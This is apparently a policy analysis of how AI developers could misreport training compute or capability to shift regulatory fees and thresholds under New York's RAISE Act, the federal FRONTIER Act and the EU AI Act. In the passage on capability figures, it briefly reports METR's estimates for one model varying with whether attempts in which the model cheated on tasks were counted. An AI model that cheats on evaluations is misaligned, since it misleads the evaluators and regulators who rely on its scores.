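A developer may have a better reason to misport than a lower fee if the figure reveals its plans. Training compute can show competitors how much a company is investing in its next model. Even if DFS keeps each report secret, D can work out from its own bill, as an owner in the four-owner district could, that the five companies reported a total of 100 units. If the total had been 70 the year before and D's own compute hadn't changed, D would know that its competitors had trained on a much larger scale. By reporting 20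 instead of 40, A could hide part of that increase and also pay a lower fee.

Besides wanting secrecy, A might want competitors or investors to think it was further ahead, and could report 60 if it expected the number to become known. That would raise its bill from $4 million to $5 million and cut everyone else's by a sixth. DFS couldn't assume that a developer was honest just because its report had raised its own bill.

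The RAISE Act exempts reports of safety incidents and internal risk assessments from New York's freedom-of-information law, but the exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements. A developer could invoke the general protection for trade secrets, but it would have to argue that its compute figure qualified. If DFS wants accurate compute reports, a clear promise of confidentiality might help more than a larger fine for underpaying. Dividing the fee equally or by revenue would avoid the problem because developers wouldn't have to make a new disclosure of compute.

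### The fee clause in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a narrower fee. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) listed it as under deliberation that month. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reported that it had five original cosponsors, from both parties.

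The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to charge large frontier developers fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". The subsection covers registration and disclosure statements, so the fees would pay for keeping a register and publishing a list, whereas New York's assessment pays for administering the whole RAISE Act.

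The Under Secretary would have much other work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists tasks including licensing independent evaluators, reviewing reports of safety incidents and revising the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. The fee clause covers none of these. Developers would also hire their own auditors directly, and the very largest would have to hire a licensed evaluator as well. When a developer pays its own auditor, a false report can't shift that cost to a competitor, but the auditor then depends on the developer for its income.

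The bill doesn't say how to divide the registration fee. A flat fee would be the obvious choice, since each company's registration should cost about the same to process. If the Under Secretary wanted the fee to vary by size, it could instead depend on AI development spending, which the bill uses to define a large frontier developer. A company would meet that definition if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That spending includes training, security and evaluation, so a company would have to decide how much of its shared data centres and staff to count. A developer would also pay slightly more whenever it spent more on security, though the fee is so small that this would hardly matter.

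A false disclosure statement or a late payment would cost a company $10,000 a day, ten times New York's daily rate. With a registration fee of perhaps a few thousand dollars, one day's penalty would cancel any saving.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* describes an earlier draft of the legislation, which would have authorised $100 million a year from the federal budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI systems. The center could have collected fees from large developers and independent evaluators in addition to that money. If a broader federal fee had to raise the $100 million from developers instead, in the proportions of the New York example, A would save $15 million by reporting half its compute.

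The FRONTIER Act could also make New York's assessment largely irrelevant. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets. If New York could no longer enforce those duties, it would have few administration costs to divide. New York's law is unaffected until Congress passes the bill.

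### Fees based on what developers believe

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes that the government cover losses from an AI catastrophe that exceed what any developer or private insurer could pay. Developers would pay a compulsory indemnity fee that rises with the risk they create. Since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate that risk, the government would survey outside experts and the developers themselves.

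The developers may know more than anyone else about the dangers of their models, but each would pay less if the survey produced a low estimate of its own risk. Unlike the New York assessment, this fee doesn't have to raise a set total, so a low estimate would cost the government money instead of raising another developer's fee. A developer might still exaggerate a rival's risks if the survey covered each company separately.

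To encourage honest answers, Trout uses the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). It is a scoring method for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of the panel will give each possible answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the panel predicted. For each answer, that part of the score is

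ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose a large panel has to say whether a model's risk is high or low. Beforehand, everyone thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the panel privately believe the risk is high. A panelist who believes the risk is high takes that belief as evidence for the 60% case and expects half the panel to agree. A panelist who believes the risk is low expects only a third to answer "high". If 60% then answer "high", the geometric mean of the predictions is about 42.5%. The answer is more common than predicted, so it scores ln(0.60/0.425), or about 0.34.

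People tend to expect their own view to be more common than others expect it to be, which is why honest answers score higher. The table shows the expected score for the answer alone, excluding the score for predictions, when everyone else is honest. The last column applies the same formula to a panel of four, counting the person's own answer in the share.

| Private belief | Answer given | Expected score, large panel | Expected score, panel of four |
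|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| High | Low | −0.19 | 0.03 |
| Low | High | −0.28 | 0.19 |
| Low | Low | 0.05 | 0.12 |

In the large panel, people score best by telling the truth, whether they believe the risk is high or low. In the panel of four, someone who believes the risk is low scores more by calling it high. Each person's answer there changes the share by 25 percentage points, which makes the chosen answer look surprisingly common. The less expected answer benefits more, because going from one vote to two doubles its share, while going from three to four adds only a third.

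Leaving out each person's own answer would remove that effect but create another problem. In the example, if someone believes the risk is low, there is a 36% chance that none of the other three will say "high". The share for "high" would then be zero, and the formula would require the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Prelec's proof assumes a panel large enough to make one person's influence negligible. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes's later paper, *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2012), gives a version for questions with two possible answers that works with as few as three people.

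Even that version doesn't remove the developers' interest in a low fee. Suppose the fee is proportional to the panel's average estimate of the risk, and all four members would honestly estimate 1%. A member that would owe $100 million could cut its bill to $75 million by answering zero. On a panel of 100, the same answer would save it only $1 million. The reward for honesty has to exceed whatever the developer can save, so a small panel would require a much larger reward for each member.

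Developers could also agree on their answers. If everyone on the panel says "low" and predicts that everyone else will too, they all score zero on both parts. They give up the small positive score they could have expected for honest answers, but they may save far more on their fees. Adding many outside experts would make such an agreement harder to organise and reduce each developer's effect on the average, but it would also reduce the influence of the private knowledge that was the reason for asking developers.

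The method also depends on people drawing similar conclusions about what others believe. That may be reasonable for a large group of experts who have read the same research. It is less plausible when one developer has seen dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model and the rest of the panel doesn't know the model exists. That developer might believe the risk is high but correctly expect almost everyone else to say "low". An honest "high" would then be rare without being surprisingly common, and the developer could get a low score despite having the best information.

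## AI thresholds and reported compute or capability

The main AI laws set their compute thresholds as fixed numbers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California, like New York, sets the line at 10^26. (Laws often give these figures in FLOP, short for floating-point operations.)

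A developer that under-reports its compute may escape these rules, but its competitors' duties stay the same.

Other developers' figures could start to matter when an authority updates a fixed threshold, or if lawmakers replace it with one tied to the largest training run. They may already matter in one part of the EU AI Act.

### The relative test in the EU AI Act

Passing 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match "the most advanced models", and a developer can argue that its model doesn't meet that standard. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission doesn't treat the standard as a fixed level of capability and expects it to change as models improve. When judging a developer's argument, the Commission will consider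 the model's training compute along with other evidence, such as benchmark scores.

Suppose a small developer's model scores 60 on a benchmark where the best model can score 90, which gives the small developer a reasonable case for an exemption. If the best model's developer publishes a score of only 70, perhaps because it tested the model with fewer attempts, the small developer looks much closer to the frontier and the Commission may reject its request. The small developer would then have to assess and reduce systemic risks because a competitor's reported score was too low.

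This is an inference from the wording, not from an observed case. The Commission judges each case individually, without a formula, and can test models itself. But the developer seeking the exemption has to supply the evidence and can't see its competitors' unpublished results.

### Updating a fixed threshold

The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold to keep up with the technology. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one.

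The pressure on compute thresholds comes from the number of models that pass them. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 operations and two had passed 10^26. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast with 90% confidence that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. They consider their central estimates closer to a lower bound because they used 2017 to 2023 data on notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones.

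*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. To cover a fixed number of models, an authority has to rank them, and the ranking may depend on what developers report. If it aims to cover 12 and two developers under-report by enough for one model each to drop out, the models ranked 13th and 14th take their places. The EU's emissions threshold, set at the 80th percentile, has the same one-for-one effect.

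Smaller lies could matter if the authority used the reports to estimate growth. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so Erben and colleagues say that a threshold meant to last six months should allow for about a doubling. Suppose true growth is 4.5-fold a year, but under-reporting by the leaders makes it look threefold. To allow for six months of growth, the authority would raise a threshold of 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^26 instead of 2.1 × 10^26. An honest developer at 1.9 × 10^26 would then stay covered, although accurate reports would have put it below the threshold.

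The House text of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, and an increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

If the leaders under-report, the Under Secretary could therefore conclude that no increase is needed, which would keep smaller developers under the rules. Exaggeration could do more lasting damage. If inflated reports led to a threshold of 3 × 10^26 and the Under Secretary later discovered the mistake, only Congress could bring a developer at 2 × 10^26 back under the rules.

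Neither law requires the regulator to average reports. Under the bill, the threshold should be the level that best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that don't, and a regulator could determine that level mostly from other evidence. How far a false report could move either threshold depends on how much weight the regulator gives the report.

### A threshold tied to the largest training run

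Kumar and Manning also studied "frontier-connected" thresholds, which move with the largest training run. One version covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. In their median forecast, this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, while the number covered by a fixed threshold would rise every year. A regulator with a limited staff would find the steadier number easier to handle.

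Erben and colleagues considered the same design and warned that leading laboratories might disclose information strategically to move the threshold, but they don't document a case of this.

Suppose five developers, A to E, have trained models with 50, 20, 8, 4 and 1 units of compute, where a unit is 10^25 operations. The rule covers any model above one-tenth of the largest reported run, and everyone but A reports honestly.

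| A reports | Cut-off | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (the truth) | 5 | A, B, C |
| 30 | 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 15 | 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 1.5 | 2 | B, C, D |
| 90 | 9 | A, B |

When A reports 30, D comes under the rules even though D's model and report haven't changed. A is still covered. To escape, it would have to report no more than 2, hiding at least 96% of its compute, and a model that led the field on so little would attract attention. A's likely motives are therefore to keep its plans secret or to burden D. If the cut-off were instead a multiple of the average, the largest firm could escape by under-reporting by much less.

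B's honest report limits how far A's under-reporting can lower the cut-off. If A reports less than 20, B has the largest reported run and the cut-off stays at 2, so the rule doesn't cover E whatever A reports. If A and B both reported 9, the cut-off would fall to 0.9 and the rule would cover E too.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could base the cut-off on the overall trend among frontier models instead of one run. A simple version would set it at one-tenth of the geometric mean of the three largest runs. With honest reports, the mean is 20 and the cut-off is 2. If A reports 30, the cut-off falls by 16% to about 1.7, compared with a 40% fall under the original rule. The rule still covers the same developers. However, this version covers D even with honest reports, so the regulator would probably choose a different fraction.

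A real change in how companies build models could have the same effect as under-reporting. If A got better results by letting its model reason for longer instead of training a larger one, the largest run would stop growing and the cut-off would stop rising. Smaller developers would then reach the cut-off sooner. Similarly, telephone companies pay a higher rate when customers leave for untaxed services.

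### How developers estimate their own compute

The Commission's guidelines describe two methods. With the hardware method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the *utilisation*, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. For example, 5,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 60 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. At 35% the total is 0.91 × 10^25, which is below the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. A developer has to guess its utilisation before training, because it only has records of it afterwards.

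The other method starts from the model's design. For most current language models, training compute C is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable values used to process each piece of text) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to produce a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 this way. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

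Developers must estimate their total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how they reached it. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring the total.

The guidelines allow an error of 30% of the reported estimate, so a developer that reports 0.8 × 10^25 in good faith could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. The margin exists because some inputs are uncertain in advance. The estimate must still reflect the developer's "best judgement", so developers aren't allowed to knowingly take 30% off. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether a low estimate was an honest error or deliberate.

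Under a relative threshold, the permitted reporting error alone could bring D under the rules. If A used 50 units, it could report 38.5 and stay within that error. The cut-off would then fall to 3.85, below D's 4 units.

### Lawful ways to count less

A developer can also lower its total by building its model differently. Under the guidelines, the total covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions. It includes the developer's fine-tuning after the main run and the compute used to generate private training data with another model, including discarded samples. It excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so a developer could reduce its total by publishing a generated dataset, although its competitors could then use the data. It also excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that score the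 main model's answers.

The most important exception may be *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The guidelines leave out the compute used to train the parent. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch might take 0.5 × 10^25 and fall below the EU threshold. They recommend that regulators account for this saving.

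They also found that enlarging a smaller trained model, instead of training from scratch, saves 20% to 76% of the compute. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to run a model can usually replace about 99% of its training compute, though each answer then costs much more. Their figures are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

Fine-tuning used to be a larger gap in compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out that a US executive order, since revoked, didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. The FRONTIER Act would count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer. In the EU, another company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, according to Orrick's *EU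 Commission* (2025). The original developer can't use that allowance for its own changes.

Distillation could also lower a relative threshold without any false report. Suppose A uses its 50-unit model only to train a 10-unit model, which it releases. If the rule counts only released models, B's 20-unit run becomes the largest counted, the cut-off falls to 2 and D comes under the rules. D would be as badly off as if A had lied, but the regulator could not punish anyone and would have to change which models the rule counts.

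### What outsiders can check

A regulator could ask for both the hardware and design estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. However, honest estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two. The lie that captures D, A's report of 30 instead of 50, is off by a factor of only 1.7 and would fit within that normal variation.

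The regulator could also estimate compute from electricity use, or ask cloud companies how many chips a customer rented and for how long. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. This is an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model in that period, because the owner may have trained ten models with a tenth of the compute each, or used some of the chips to serve customers. Spending on chips or cloud services gives a similar upper limit on what one model cost to train.

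These checks work less well against a developer that deliberately misreports. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures with one another can't detect fraud, because the developer can falsify them all consistently. Cloud records would help, but a developer could split its training between several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same corporate group as their cloud provider. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from other governments. Employees know things that metering would not reveal, so the study also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers.

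Benchmark scores can also point to under-reporting. If a model scores far higher than expected for its reported compute, its developer may have used more than it reported. A better training method or distillation from a larger model could also explain the score, so an unusually high score can justify an investigation but doesn't prove a false report.

Public estimates of compute are likely to be weakest for the closed models of 2026, which would set a relative threshold. Erben and colleagues described compute reporting as unusual in 2025 and wrote that, of several makers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training. The database that Kumar and Manning used, from the research group Epoch AI, had compute estimates for more than 450 models, but recent models took some months to appear. If a company reveals neither its chips nor its model's size and training data, an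 outsider has to estimate compute from benchmark scores or likely spending. Scores have become a worse guide to training compute because developers now gain more from later training stages and longer reasoning.

### Capability figures

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by basing thresholds on what a model can do. An early draft of California's SB 1047, described by Pistillo and Villalobos, would have covered models expected to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the comparison was fixed to 2024, later reports couldn't have moved it. The final version dropped the performance test, and the governor vetoed the bill.

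Even an outside evaluator can have trouble producing one number for a model's ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, to more than 270 hours, when it counted them as successes.

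Suppose five developers must all adopt stricter security once their models' average horizon reaches 40 hours. Four of the models have horizons of 8, 10, 12 and 14 hours, and the fifth has the range that METR found.

| Way of combining the five figures | Fifth model at 11.3 hours | Fifth model at 270 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.1 | 62.8 |
| Geometric mean | 10.9 | 20.5 |
| Median | 11.3 | 12 |

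With the mean, how cheating by one model is counted decides whether all five companies face the new duty, even though nobody has lied. The geometric mean and the median stay below 40 either way. But if the fifth model really can do 270-hour tasks, a safety rule should respond to it, and a rule based on either of those averages would miss that advance. Testing each model against the trigger separately would put the duty only on the company whose model exceeds it. The dispute over cheating would remain, but it would affect only that company.

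Laboratories' own measures of how much research their AI does are even harder to combine. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and that its own models made the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

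A company asked for "the share of research done by AI" could defend an answer of 26% or 80%, depending on what it counted. OpenAI's milestone isn't a percentage. If four companies each reported 30% and a fifth could report either 26% or 80%, the average would be 29% or 40%. If duties for all five began when the average reached 35%, the fifth company's choice of definition would determine whether they applied. An authority would have to define the task, the amount of human supervision and the evidence before it could sensibly use such figures in a rule.

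### Commitments that depend on rivals

A company can create a similar problem for itself by making a safety commitment depend on its competitors' progress. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

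Suppose a company with such a policy lacks adequate safeguards and considers six months a significant lead. If it is really four months ahead of its nearest rival, it should keep developing its model under the policy. But if the rival hides its best model and appears eight months behind, the company pauses and may lose its lead. If the company is really eight months ahead but the rival exaggerates its progress and appears only four months behind, the company continues development it would otherwise have paused, which puts the public at greater risk.

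The mechanism resembles a pooled threshold, but no authority collects the figures and the rival has no duty to reveal an unreleased model. "Burden shift" applies only loosely, because a rival that stays silent hasn't made a false report. The company also interprets the evidence itself, so if it wants to continue, it can choose to believe a rival's boast.

Several companies with similar policies could keep one another from pausing. If each exaggerates its progress to impress investors, each will believe its competitors are close behind and that it lacks the lead that would require it to pause. Like property owners who declare too little because they expect their neighbours to do the same, a company gains little by being the only one to tell the truth. This is a prediction from the incentives, and nobody has shown that exaggeration has prevented a pause.

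### Reasons to report high

Developers have reasons to exaggerate, particularly about capability, because customers prefer capable models, investors want evidence of progress, and researchers like to work at the leading laboratory. Under the rule tied to the largest run, A would already face the duties, so claiming 90 units instead of 50 would not add to them. But the claim would raise the cut-off to 9 and exempt C, whether or not A intended that.

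Erben and colleagues describe a more deliberate version. A company could disclose a model's impressive capabilities without releasing it, to influence when a regulator reviews its threshold or how much the regulator changes it. Smaller competitors might then face assessments they hadn't planned for, or no longer be assessed, depending on how the regulator responded.

The motives to report high and low don't necessarily cancel out, because a developer can give different figures to different audiences. It might tell investors that it spent 4 × 10^25 operations on a project and tell the Commission that the model used 0.9 × 10^25. Both figures could be true if most of the compute went on experiments and on the parent model from which this one was distilled. A regulator that compares the two statements would at least know which questions to ask.

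Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that fails to notify it of a model up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. If avoiding the rules saved that company €20 million, the maximum fine would make hiding the model unprofitable on average once the chance of discovery exceeded about 2%. A real fine might be much smaller, and the Commission would first have to show that the developer's estimate was more than an honest error.

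Companies that exaggerate face a different risk, because materially false statements to investors can lead to fraud claims. But a high score from a favourable test may be accurate. Neither kind of penalty would compensate D for the work it had done to comply with rules that shouldn't have covered it.

### Fixed numbers and outside evaluators

When a threshold is fixed, one developer's reports can't change it for the others, and developers know where it is before they start training. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated, because each year's progress puts more ordinary models above it, while better methods may let a dangerous model stay below it. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

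A regulator could also announce increases in advance. If it multiplied a threshold of 10^26 by four each year, the threshold would be 4 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 × 10^27 after two. Current reports would not affect these figures, and developers could plan around them. But if training runs grew more slowly than the schedule, the threshold could rise above the compute used to train any model, so the regulator would need a way to stop the increases. Erben and colleagues suggest a looser version, in which regulators publish non-binding projections and a permanent expert body keeps the threshold under review.

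For capability, third-party measurement is the stronger option. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for third-party evaluators and for an antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate on safety. If companies agreed to slow down together, each would need to know how far the others had progressed, and an evaluator with access to all of them could check this without revealing their secrets to each other.

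An outside evaluator removes the developer's control over the score but doesn't settle what the score should measure. METR is outside OpenAI, and its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol still differed by a factor of more than 20. The European Commission also expects that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. A regulator would therefore have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating before anyone saw the results. The evaluator would also need access to unreleased models, because a developer could otherwise keep its strongest one out of the comparison.
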